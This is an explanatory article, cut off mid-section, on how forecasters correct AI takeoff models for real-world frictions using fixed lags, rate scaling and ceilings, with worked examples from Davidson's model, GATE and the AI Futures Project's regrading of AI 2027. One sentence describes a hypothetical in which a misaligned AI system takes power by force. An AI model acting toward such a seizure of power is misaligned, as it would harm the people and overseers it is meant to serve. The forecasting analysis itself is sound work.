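# Fixed delays, slowed growth and ceilings as ways to represent frictions in AI takeoff forecasts

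## What takeoff forecasts predict and what frictions do to them

In forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the period in which AI goes from substantial to overwhelming capability or impact. Forecasters measure it between two milestones, such as AI that can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work and AI that can do all of it. The date AI reaches a milestone is that milestone's arrival date, and the time between the two milestones is the takeoff duration. Researchers estimate both with computer models of AI research and the economy. These models leave out many frictions, such as building permits and staff retraining, that would make real progress slower or smaller than the models indicate. To allow for these frictions, a forecaster can move a model's whole path later, stretch it in time, or put a ceiling on it. Each method affects the arrival dates and takeoff duration differently.

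### From inputs to a trajectory

The Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson presented in 2023 while working for the foundation Open Philanthropy, is a growth model that estimates how quickly AI could take over cognitive work. It centres on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. For the largest AI training run at any time,

effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent.

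The user of Davidson's model enters assumptions about how much effective compute AI needs to do a given share of tasks, how fast investment grows, and how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. Davidson's best guess was that training artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically every cognitive task as well as a human professional, would take 10³⁶ arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms. He guessed that training AI that can do 20% of those tasks would take 10³², a ten-thousandth as much.

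The program then moves forward in time steps. In each step, it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, converts that into the share of tasks AI can do, and assigns AI that share of the work in software research, chip research and the wider economy. The extra research and output make effective compute grow faster in the next step. This is a feedback loop, in which AI progress or output raises the inputs to further progress or output.

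The model produces a year-by-year path for software, hardware, spending, world output and the share of tasks that AI could automate. Takeoff length is the number of years between that share crossing 20% and reaching 100%. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, takeoff lasts about 5 years. With human investment alone and no feedback loop, it lasts about 12. Davidson also ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. Among the runs that reached 100% before 2100, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, a tenth lasted less than 0.8 years and a tenth lasted more than 12.5. The median year for reaching 100% was 2043.

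The second model, *GATE* (2025), comes from the research institute Epoch AI and combines an account of AI development with a standard model of economic growth. In the model, investment buys compute, compute automates tasks, and the added output pays for more investment. Epoch AI describes the results as forecasts conditional on the chosen assumptions, not as its own predictions.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, released its *AI Futures Model* in December 2025. The model extrapolates AI performance on coding tasks and simulates how much AI speeds up software research at a leading AI company. Its milestones include the automated coder (AC), which can replace such a company's whole coding staff, and superintelligence (ASI), which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group also compared its work with the two older models, Davidson's Full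 Takeoff Model and GATE. Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and with updated inputs his model gives median AGI dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE gives 2034 with its median inputs.

A baseline trajectory is a forecast path that has not yet been corrected for frictions, and the AI Futures Project's published dates are close to one by design. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which revised the project's model in August, states that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes, for instance, government intervention to slow AI. In November the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, an acceleration that the model had treated as very unlikely. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues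 (2026) kept only the simulated trajectories that fit METR's estimate and added several simpler extrapolations in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect AI that can take over all AI research to arrive in 2027, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

### Capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff

AI may be able to do a job years before anyone uses it for that job. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* therefore distinguishes capabilities takeoff, which concerns what AI systems can do, from impact takeoff, which concerns their effect on the world.

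Davidson's main measure is the time between AI being able to "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks and 100% of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from doing it in 2020. It measures capabilities, so a task can count even if nobody has switched to AI. A task counts if the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and organisations could complete them within a year if they made this a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does the task. Davidson concedes that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point, but it has a rough economic meaning. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of that went to labour, so AI that could do a fifth of the work could add something like $10 trillion a year.

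Davidson measures impact takeoff by economic growth, for example by the time it takes annual growth in world output to rise from 5% to 20%. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, had earlier proposed a test without fixed growth rates as endpoints, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The test is based on the ratio between successive doubling times. A correction that delays the whole path or stretches it evenly does not change those ratios, so they are informative about how sharply growth accelerates but of little use for showing how such a correction changes the dates.

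The gap between the two kinds of takeoff can be large. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that AI would go from being able to do 20% of economic tasks to being able to do all of them in about 3 years. If AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues its developers' intended goals, he guesses that it would take about 10 years to go from actually doing 20% of these tasks to doing more than 95%. New technologies such as computers and the internet took decades to show up in economic growth. Workers and organisations who stand to lose will also try to block their replacement, and people will hesitate to hand over important decisions even to AI they have good reason to trust.

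Davidson holds this view weakly, because impact can also rise faster than capability. An AI company might keep its best systems for its own research and start selling their services only once they are superhuman. Adoption lags might shrink as AI improves. In the extreme case, regulation keeps AI almost entirely out of the economy until a misaligned system takes power by force, and then nearly all of the impact comes at once.

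Davidson expects the two to stay close together within AI research, since regulation is lighter there and the companies have strong reasons to use what they build. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* makes a similar point about the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence emerges within about a year. Most of that takeoff happens within AI companies, where factory build times and regulation hardly matter, and the takeoff ends with a data centre full of superintelligent systems in an otherwise unchanged world.

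A forecaster who corrects for a friction has to state whether the correction applies to AI's capabilities, its impact, or both. A rule that keeps AI out of hospitals slows its impact on medicine but may have little effect on capabilities. A shortage of data centres can slow both, because developers need the same chips to train new systems and to run existing ones.

### Why duration matters as well as date

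Two forecasters can agree that AGI will arrive in 2040 but disagree about when AI will be able to do a fifth of all cognitive work. One may expect this by 2030, the other only in 2039. Davidson gives several reasons why the difference matters. A longer takeoff leaves more time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point at which it is too late to respond. It also gives safety researchers more time with systems that resemble the dangerous ones in structure and behaviour but cannot yet do catastrophic harm, and Davidson expects work on such systems to be particularly valuable. In a short takeoff, AI progress has less time to spread around the world, so fewer actors matter and one of them is more likely to gain a decisive lead over the others.

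In the Full Takeoff Model, a change in assumptions can move AGI's arrival date and the duration of takeoff in the same direction or in opposite directions, so an adjustment to one is no guide to the other. If the effective compute needed for AGI stays fixed, but the compute needed for AI that can do 20% of tasks rises to nearly the same level, takeoff becomes shorter because the gap between the two requirements is smaller. AGI also arrives later, because partly capable AI has less time to help with research. Lowering the requirement for AGI instead makes AGI arrive earlier and takeoff shorter. When Davidson reduced the median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ operations, the median arrival date moved from 2043 to late 2033 and the median duration fell from 2.9 years to 1.7.

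### What counts as a friction

A friction is anything that makes real progress or deployment slower or smaller than the baseline trajectory. For example, most jobs are bundles of connected tasks arranged around one person who knows the context, and a firm has to rearrange those tasks before AI can take over some of them. Chips can't be used until there is a data centre with power and cooling to house them. Workers whose tasks AI takes over may need retraining before they are useful elsewhere. Licensing rules reserve some work, such as prescribing medicine, for people with a certificate, and while those rules are in force they apply however good AI becomes.

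Each takeoff model includes some frictions and omits others, so a correction should cover only the omitted ones. For example, a task that would need ten years of reorganisation before AI could do it does not meet Davidson's definition of "readily", so a forecaster who adds a ten-year reorganisation lag to the date of the 20% milestone counts the same obstacle twice. The only lag left to add is the year or less that the definition allows, plus any time organisations lose by not making the change a priority. The Full Takeoff Model also includes a delay between chip research and the production of the newest chips, but it omits any delay in moving displaced workers to other tasks.

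*GATE* makes rapid expansion of compute and other capital costly, and it lets tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back total output. Displaced workers in the model either move smoothly to other tasks or leave the labour force for good, with no retraining periods or job searches. In the AI Futures Model, better algorithms at first took effect without a new training run. Lifland and colleagues added that training time in the August revision, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Forecasts from the revised model therefore no longer need a manual correction for it.

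### One baseline, three corrections

A small example shows how the corrections differ. In the baseline trajectory, AI can do 20% of tasks 3 years from now and 100% of tasks 6 years from now, so takeoff lasts 3 years.

| Correction | AI can do 20% of tasks | AI can do 100% of tasks | Takeoff duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | year 3 | year 6 | 3 years |
| Fixed lag of 2 years | year 5 | year 8 | 3 years |
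| Rate scaling at 0.6 from today | year 5 | year 10 | 5 years |
| Level ceiling at 60% of tasks | year 3 | never | none |

A fixed lag delays every point of the trajectory by the same amount of time. Rate scaling runs the trajectory at a constant fraction of its baseline speed, starting from an anchor date, which here is today. At 0.6 of the baseline speed, 3 years of baseline progress take 5 years, and 6 years take 10.

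The lag and the rate scaling both put the 20% milestone at year 5, so someone who watches AI reach that milestone on schedule cannot tell from the date which correction was right. Full automation is then 3 years away under the lag and 5 years away under the scaling. Changing the length of the lag does not remove the disagreement. A lag of 4 years would match the scaled path's date for full automation, year 10, but it would put the 20% milestone at year 7, because a fixed lag does not change the time between the two.

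A ceiling is an upper limit, either on the level that AI reaches or on the speed of change. The example uses a level ceiling, which might come from a legal cap on the size of training runs, a policy that users of *GATE* can simulate. The ceiling has no effect until the trajectory reaches 60%, so the first milestone still arrives in year 3. While the ceiling holds, the second milestone has no arrival date, so takeoff between the two has no duration. This can make summary statistics misleading. Davidson's percentiles for takeoff duration cover only runs that reach 100% before 2100, so if a forecaster added a permanent ceiling to some runs, those runs would drop out of the duration figures instead of lengthening them. The ceiling would show up only in the distribution of arrival dates, as a larger share of runs in which full automation does not come by the end of the century.

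## Fixed lags

With a fixed lag of τ (tau) years, a baseline trajectory x(t) becomes the corrected trajectory

y(t) = x(t − τ).

On any date, the corrected path is where the baseline was τ years earlier. This suits a delay between two different things, such as AI being able to do a task and firms using it for that task. It works less well for something that people can already measure, such as the size of the largest AI training run to date, because the formula also changes the present value. A two-year lag would replace the run's known size with the baseline's value from two years ago. To delay the growth of training runs by two years, a forecaster would have to assume that growth stops for two years and then resumes.

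### What a lag changes and what it preserves

If the baseline reaches a milestone at time T, the corrected path reaches it at T + τ, so takeoff duration stays the same:

(T₂ + τ) − (T₁ + τ) = T₂ − T₁.

A lag also preserves the growth rate at each level of output. If world output is growing at 10% a year when it reaches $200 trillion in the baseline, it is also growing at 10% a year when it reaches $200 trillion on the lagged path. But on any given date while growth is accelerating, the lagged path grows more slowly than the baseline because it is at an earlier stage.

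The ratios between successive doubling times stay the same too. In an example from the *Takeoff speeds report*, world output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1. The ratios are 3, 4 and 2, and Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more a fast takeoff. With a lag of 5 years, the four doublings end in years 29, 37, 39 and 40 instead of 24, 32, 34 and 35, but they still take 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, so takeoff is just as fast by this measure. A fixed lag of any length gives people more time to prepare before takeoff starts but no extra time once it is under way.

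### What a lag costs on a given date

Suppose the baseline grows exponentially at rate g, so that x(t) = x₀e^(gt). Then

y(t) = x₀e^(g(t − τ)) = e^(−gτ) x(t).

At a steady 3% growth rate, a 5-year lag keeps output at a constant 86% of what it would have been without the lag. A rule that permanently reduced output by 14% would produce the same path, so as long as growth stays at 3%, output data cannot show whether the friction is a lag or a percentage discount.

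The effects of a lag and a discount diverge when growth changes. If growth rises to 30% and stays there, an economy with a 5-year lag falls to 22% of baseline output, while one with a 14% discount stays at 86%. The discount then amounts to a delay of only half a year, because an economy growing at 30% makes up the missing output in that time. A forecaster who has measured a friction under ordinary growth therefore has to decide whether it is a lag or a discount before applying it to a takeoff.

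When the growth rate varies, the gap depends on all the growth in the last τ years:

x(t) / y(t) = exp( ∫ g(s) ds ), with the integral running from t − τ to t.

The same lag therefore opens a wider gap as growth accelerates. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives the Full Takeoff Model's median doubling times for world output in the years before AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks. The last column below shows the gap a one-year lag would open if output had been doubling at that pace throughout the previous year.

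| Years before AI can automate all cognitive tasks | Doubling time of world output | Output lost to a one-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 8% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 25% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 63% |

Growth was slower at the start of each of those years than at the end, so the losses are somewhat too high, especially in the last row.

### Late adoption in poorer countries

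*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) uses a fixed lag to estimate what developing countries would lose by adopting AI later than the leading economies. In its model, production consists of many tasks, all of them necessary, and firms automate each task once a machine is cheaper than a worker. Machine costs fall at a steady rate, so firms automate the easy tasks first and the hard ones later.

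Poorer countries face the same tasks and the same fall in costs. But machines are more expensive to use there, because of costly finance, unreliable power or a shortage of engineers, and labour is cheaper. Each task therefore becomes worth automating later, and the delay is the same for every task:

D = h × log₂(R).

Here D is the lag, h is the time it takes machine costs to halve, and R is the ratio of machine costs to labour costs in the poorer country divided by the same ratio in the richer country. If R is 10 and costs halve every 3 years, the lag is about 10 years. The lag is fixed because costs fall at a steady rate, so a given percentage handicap always takes the same time to overcome.

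In the central scenario, automation in the leading economies takes 15 years and raises their annual growth from 2% to 18%. Developing countries receive the same boost of 16 percentage points 10 years later. Latham-Proença chose 10 years partly by looking at how long earlier digital technologies took to reach poor countries. The study compares two paths for the same developing countries, one with the lag and one without it, so their starting income and ordinary growth cancel out. Following the study's equations year by year gives these results:

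| Year | Growth boost without the lag | Growth boost with the lag | Income without the lag ÷ income with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 points | 0 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 10.2 points | 0 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 16 points | 2.4 points | 2.7 |
| 20 | 16 points | 10.2 points | 4.4 |
| 25 | 16 points | 16 points | 4.95 |

The lag is 10 years throughout, but the income gap keeps widening until both paths receive the full boost. It then stays at a ratio of e^(0.16 × 10) = 4.95. If the boost later faded, the gap would close by itself, because it depends only on growth over the last 10 years. If growth kept accelerating, the gap would keep widening.

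The study covers 5.4 billion people with an average income of $4,200 a year, excluding China, which is counted as a leading economy. At a 4% discount rate, the income lost over 25 years has a present value of $1.25 quadrillion. Latham-Proença also estimates the welfare loss in CG dollars, a unit from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Raising one person's income by 1% for one year is worth about CG$500, and saving a life is worth CG$3.3 million. The estimated loss from the 10-year lag is CG$6.14 quadrillion, equivalent to 1.86 billion lives. Shortening the lag to 9 years would be worth CG$381 trillion, or about 115 million lives.

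These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, and Latham-Proença calls the central number "too fragile for a literal bet". If machines take over only half of the tasks that people still do, growth peaks at 7.7% and the welfare loss falls to CG$2.28 quadrillion. With complete automation, a 5-year lag costs CG$3.71 quadrillion and a 20-year lag costs CG$7.57 quadrillion. Doubling the lag from 10 to 20 years adds less than a quarter to the loss, mainly because the calculation stops at year 25. With a 20-year lag, the income gap would keep widening until year 35, when people would have about 4% of the income they would have had without the lag.

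The lag is also hard to separate from the speed of takeoff. If automation takes 5 years instead of 15 and the lag stays at 10, the welfare loss rises to CG$9 quadrillion. Latham-Proença points out that this combination is hard to justify, because a faster fall in machine costs shortens both the takeoff and the lag. In the model, if costs fell three times as fast, takeoff would last 5 years, the lag would be 3.3 years, and the final income ratio would be only 1.7. A forecaster who runs a model at many speeds should therefore be wary of adding the same lag to every run, even if the lag is constant within each one.

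The study may still be too optimistic, because a lag implies that developing countries eventually get the whole boost. Lasting differences in institutions or ownership of capital could make the boost smaller as well as later. The size of the returns could also change the lag. Latham-Proença expects very high returns to speed up adoption where weak incentives are holding it back, but to do less where power, skills or machines are in short supply.

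### When adopters wait different times

Adopters rarely all wait equally long. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release. Healthcare AI that matches human diagnosticians in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and training. A distributed lag allows for such differences by averaging the baseline over many earlier dates:

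y(t) = ∫ w(s) x(t − s) ds, with the integral running from 0 to infinity,

where w(s) is the share of adopters who are s years behind. A convenient choice is w(s) = ηe^(−ηs), which gives an average wait of 1/η years. The response rate η (eta) is higher when adopters respond faster. This choice is equivalent to

dy/dt = η(x − y),

so the corrected path moves towards the baseline at a rate proportional to the gap between them. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) proposes an equation of this type for a country that imports AI technology instead of developing its own.

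If the baseline grows exponentially at rate g, the corrected path settles at a constant fraction A of it. Substituting y = Ax gives gA = η(1 − A), and therefore

A = η / (η + g).

Smoothing an exponential path in this way lowers its level but not its growth rate. Under steady growth, a distributed lag therefore looks just like a fixed lag or a percentage discount. It behaves differently when growth speeds up, as this comparison for an average wait of 5 years shows.

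| Growth rate (continuous) | Output with a fixed lag of 5 years | Output with a distributed lag averaging 5 years | Fixed lag that would cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% of baseline | 87% of baseline | 4.7 years |
| 30% | 22% | 40% | 3.1 years |
| 100% | 0.7% | 17% | 1.8 years |

The distributed lag causes less delay because some adopters wait only a few months. In a fast-growing economy, these early adopters' technology is so far ahead of everyone else's that they account for most of the output. The effective delay therefore shrinks as growth accelerates. A milestone in a long period of 3% growth would arrive 4.7 years late, and one well into a period of 30% growth would arrive only 3.1 years late, so the time between them would fall by about 1.6 years.

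The opposite can happen when the milestones are shares of a fixed total. Suppose the share of tasks that AI can do rises evenly from 0 to 100% over 10 years, and adopters wait 2 years on average. Actual automation reaches 20% about 1.7 years late, 95% about 3.3 years late and 99% about 6.1 years late, because the slowest adopters delay the last few per cent. The time between the 20% and 95% milestones grows from 7.5 to 9.1 years.

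Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, models slow adoption without a lag. Chen multiplies the share of tasks that AI can do by the fraction of those tasks that firms have automated, which follows an S-curve over time. That fraction depends only on the date, so firms automate a task that AI has just become able to do as widely as one it could already do ten years ago, whereas a lag would delay the new task. While the fraction is rising, automation grows faster than AI's capabilities. Once the fraction levels off, at 80% in Chen's calibration, automation stays permanently at that percentage of the tasks AI can do.

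### The deployment lag missing from the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's slide presentation *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* lists the assumption of "no lag between developing and deploying AI" among the Full Takeoff Model's limitations. In the model, AI starts doing a task as soon as it can "readily" do it, which leaves out the reorganisation of up to a year that the definition of "readily" allows.

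Davidson says that the missing lag probably makes the model's growth rates for world output too high. Adding a fixed lag shows how much lower they would be. One year before AI can automate all cognitive tasks, the model's median doubling time for world output is 0.7 years. With a one-year lag, it would be 2.4 years, the model's figure for two years before that milestone. With a 5-year lag, output would be doubling every 8.4 years when AI became able to do all cognitive tasks, or growing about 9% a year, which is fast by historical standards but far from an explosion. The impact takeoff would start 5 years later than the model forecasts and last as long as the model forecasts.

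This calculation assumes that slower deployment does not delay AI's capabilities. More generally, a friction acts as a pure lag only if it lies outside the feedback loop and delays every milestone by the same amount.

A friction lies outside the loop if the delayed activity has no effect on the baseline. If hospitals adopt diagnostic AI three years late and this does not affect AI research or investment, AI's capabilities develop as before and its effect on medicine comes three years later. But in the Full Takeoff Model, AI also does research and adds to the output that pays for larger training runs. Davidson notes that if early systems have these effects later, AGI arrives later and takeoff is slower, so a delay inside the loop does not simply move the same path to later dates. He expects these delays to be short in both chip production and AI research, because neither deals directly with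 customers.

To leave takeoff duration unchanged, the friction must also delay both milestones equally, because the duration changes by the second lag minus the first. In a 3-year takeoff, a 4-year lag for the first milestone and a 2-year lag for the second would leave only 1 year between them. Davidson thinks weaker AI systems may face longer lags than stronger ones, which would make takeoff faster. His definition of "readily" partly allows for this, because it requires any reorganisation for a task to take less than a year at both milestones. The time firms actually take could still fall as AI improves.

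Latham-Proença's model meets both conditions by assumption. In the model, adoption in developing countries does not affect the leading economies, and all countries have the same mix of tasks. If poorer countries do more physical work and machines learn to do it later than other work, a single lag does not fit the whole transition, and the 10-year lag is best read as an average.

Davidson expects takeoff to last about 30% longer than the Full Takeoff Model's simulations suggest, a change that no fixed lag could produce. His adjustment allows for slow deployment in AI research, the time displaced workers need to move to other tasks, and unmodelled work such as gathering data.

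## Slowed growth rates

To make a takeoff last 30% longer, as Davidson expects it to, a forecaster can run it at 1/1.3, or about 77%, of its baseline speed. With a constant speed k and an anchor date t₀, rate scaling gives the corrected trajectory

y(t) = x(t₀ + k(t − t₀)).

Rate scaling slows a baseline forecast from a chosen anchor date. The slowed and baseline trajectories agree at that date, and each year after it brings k years of baseline progress, where k is less than 1. Unlike a fixed lag, rate scaling suits quantities that people can already measure, because anchoring it today leaves today's value unchanged.

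### Later milestones slip further

If the baseline reaches a milestone at time T, the corrected trajectory reaches it at

T′ = t₀ + (T − t₀) / k.

The milestone therefore slips by (T − t₀)(1/k − 1), which grows in proportion to its distance from the anchor date. At half speed, a milestone 2 years after the anchor date comes 2 years late, and one 10 years after it comes 10 years late. Takeoff duration becomes

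T₂′ − T₁′ = (T₂ − T₁) / k.

The anchor date cancels out of this last formula, so moving it changes the milestone dates but not the duration of takeoff. In the earlier example, scaling by 0.6 from today moved the 20% and 100% milestones to years 5 and 10. With an anchor date 2 years from now, they move to years 3.7 and 8.7 instead. Both are 16 months earlier, but takeoff still lasts 5 years. The duration changes only if the anchor date falls between the milestones, because the slower speed then applies to just part of the takeoff.

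Rate scaling multiplies the growth rate at each level of output by a factor k, whereas a fixed lag leaves it unchanged. If k is 0.6, growth of 10% a year at a given level becomes 6%.

Slowing a forecast to a fraction k of its baseline speed from date t₀ creates a lag that keeps growing and equals (1 − k)(t − t₀) years at date t. At 0.6 of the baseline speed, the lag grows by about 5 months a year and reaches 5 years after 12.5 years. If the baseline economy grows at a steady 3% a year, output is then 86% of the baseline, the same as with a fixed 5-year lag. Output stays at 86% with the fixed lag, but on the slowed path it falls to 55% by 50 years after t₀.

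### Stretching *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has used rate scaling to update its best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The scenario, published in April 2025, describes how AI might progress through the end of 2027, with a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence during that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, though their median forecasts were somewhat later.

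The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February 2026, compared the scenario with events so far. It found that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. The anchor date is April 2025, when the authors published the scenario. Takeoff begins 1.75 years after that date, in January 2027, and ends 2.67 years after it, in December 2027. At 65% speed, the intervals become

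1.75 / 0.65 ≈ 2.7 years and 2.67 / 0.65 ≈ 4.1 years.

The table compares the result with a fixed lag that gives takeoff the same starting date.

| | Original scenario | Fixed lag of 11 months | Rate scaling at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated coding | January 2027 | December 2027 | December 2027 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | November 2028 | May 2029 |
| Takeoff duration | 11 months | 11 months | 17 months |

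With growth rates scaled down, the AI Futures Project puts the period between automated coding and superintelligence at late 2027 to mid-2029. The scaling delays the start by 11 months and the end by 17, so someone planning for this period would have half a year more than with a fixed delay.

Starting the stretch in January 2026, the time of the grading, would be a mistake. At 65% speed, AI had by then only reached the stage that the scenario assigned to late September 2025, so this start date would ignore a delay of three months. Takeoff would still last 17 months, but it would run from July 2027 to December 2028, about five months too early.

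The result also depends on which forecast is stretched. When the scenario came out, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median forecast of 2028 for a superhuman coder, an AI somewhat more capable than the automated coder. Stretching that median at the same speed gives a date between mid-2029 and the end of 2030, well after the December 2027 obtained from the scenario.

### How the AI Futures Project measured the pace

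For each quantitative prediction, the AI Futures Project estimated a multiplier, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so its valuation grew at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

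Other measures gave very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, though the project thought that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than that of GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were also on pace.

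The overall figure depends on how the project combines these results. Averaging across categories of prediction gave between 58% and 66%. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. The project preferred to average categories because 7 of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, which it considers a smaller source of uncertainty than the capabilities developers get from a given amount of computing power. At 84%, takeoff would last 13 months, from May 2027 to June 2028.

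A pace also depends on the baseline it is measured against. One of the measures was METR's coding time horizon, the length of coding task, in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. At an 80% success rate, the project found progress at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from its 2025 model. The same data gave a pace of only 0.66 relative to the graph the project had originally published, which contained an error and showed a steeper path.

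Rate scaling also assumes that the forecast was right about the situation on the anchor date. The AI Futures Project later decided that it had overestimated the early-2025 level of research uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI software. As a result, its estimates for the end of 2025 were close to the value it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. Uplift was behind the forecast, but partly because it had started from a lower level than assumed. In August, the project acknowledged that this makes pace a less natural way to describe the shortfall.

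### Slower growth in computing power and staff

The stretched dates assume that AI keeps progressing at 65% of the scenario's speed. The AI Futures Project expected progress to slow further, before any speedup from AI doing research, because companies would not be able to keep increasing their computing power and research staff as quickly. It used the AI Futures Model to estimate the effect. First it switched off the expected slowdown in input growth and adjusted the model until takeoff happened on the stretched dates. Then it switched the slowdown back on, which moved takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

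The slowdown in inputs delayed the start of takeoff by about half a year and its end by about a year, which lengthened takeoff from 17 months to about two years. This estimate may be too long because the model leaves out AI's contribution to chip research, which would speed up takeoff.

Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was then 2029, later than the adjusted date, but he expected takeoff to take only about a year. Rate scaling cannot produce both, because delaying coding automation even to the start of 2029 requires a k of about 0.47, which would stretch the scenario's 11-month takeoff to almost two years. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, had a median of about two years for takeoff, but expected full coding automation only in the early 2030s.

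### The August regrade

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures and the averaging method. They had also changed their grading method, dropping older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the late-2025 computing figures, and estimating research uplift separately for public and internal AI systems. The higher estimate therefore does not by itself show that progress had accelerated since February.

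For its dates, the AI Futures Project used a pace of 75%, which puts automated coding in mid-2027, and also considered 60%, which puts it in early 2028. It gives the calculation explicitly, with 2025.25, the beginning of April 2025, as the anchor date:

(2027 − 2025.25) × (1 / 0.75) + 2025.25 ≈ 2027.6.

The same formula gives these dates for the whole takeoff:

| Pace relative to *AI 2027* | Fully automated coding | Superintelligence | Takeoff duration |
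|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | September 2029 | 18 months |
| 70% | October 2027 | January 2029 | 16 months |
| 75% | August 2027 | October 2028 | 15 months |
| 90% | March 2027 | March 2028 | 12 months |

Going from 60% to 90% moves the first milestone by a year and the second by a year and a half. Each grade is an average since April 2025, so neither grade alone can show whether progress was slow throughout or was set back early and then continued at full speed.

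### Can one speed cover a whole takeoff?

By November, one indicator was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's work at Anthropic that AI had sped up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, which they calculated put the AI-driven speedup five months ahead of the scenario. By that measure, about 24 months of the scenario's progress had happened in 19 months, roughly 1.25 times the scenario's pace. Three months earlier, research uplift, a closely related measure, had been well behind the other indicators.

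The evidence for this reversal is hard for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even if correct, the estimate covers only one part of the scenario at one time, and applying a pace of 1.25 to every later milestone would require a further assumption.

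Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions that assumption. METR studied the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often accept that AI may soon automate this work, but think that progress in other fields will depend on outside factors, such as how quickly anyone can collect data. If they are right, the first half of a takeoff could be fast and the second half slow, and no single k would describe both.

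The AI Futures Model gives some support for using one factor. In its simulations, takeoff tends to be fast when automated coding arrives early, because some of the same assumptions determine both. The AI Futures Project measured how quickly successive doublings of research uplift shorten after AI has taken over AI research. They shortened at least as sharply as in the median case of the project's 2025 takeoff model in 17% of all simulations, and in about 35% of those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. A forecaster who learns that progress is slower than expected therefore has some reason to expect a slower takeoff too.

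Kokotajlo was not sure that this correlation is real. If coding automation comes late, companies will have had more time to accumulate computing power, so AI that reaches the threshold could improve very quickly. Rate scaling rules this out because it slows the growth of computing power along with everything else. In the February grading, computing power was mostly on pace while several other measures were behind, a mismatch that would produce such a stockpile.

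### When a constant drag stretches time

A grade measures how fast AI has progressed relative to a forecast. To judge whether the same k will apply later, a forecaster needs to know how the friction affects the process that produces progress. For example, a review requirement might act as a constant drag, making every unit of research effort 20% less productive. Whether this drag stretches the forecast's timeline depends on where the research effort comes from.

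Suppose first that the speed of progress depends only on the level that AI has already reached:

x′ = f(x).

Here x′ is the rate of change of x. With the drag, progress at each level is k times as fast, so y′ = k·f(y). The scaled trajectory satisfies this equation exactly, because differentiating y(t) = x(t₀ + k(t − t₀)) gives

y′(t) = k·x′(t₀ + k(t − t₀)) = k·f(y(t)).

For any function f, if x′ = f(x), a drag that halves the growth rate doubles the time x takes to reach a given level. This holds even when growth is explosive. For example, suppose x′ = x²/10 and x starts at 1. Without drag, x reaches 2 after 5 years, 4 after 7.5 years and 8 after 8.75 years, and it becomes infinite after 10. The drag moves these points to 10, 15, 17.5 and 20 years, so it delays the explosion but does not prevent it.

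The same holds for a system of several variables, such as software, chips and world output, if the friction slows all of them by the same proportion. If it slows software research but chip production continues at its old speed, the combined trajectory is not a stretched copy of the baseline. The result also fails if progress depends on something tied to calendar time, such as the number of researchers that universities train each year, because the friction slows the research but not the arrival of new researchers.

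### When a constant drag becomes a lag

*GATE* contains an equation for software research that shows what happens in that case. It comes from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones, which later researchers adapted to particular technologies. With slightly different symbols, it is

S′/S = θ·I^λ·S^(−β).

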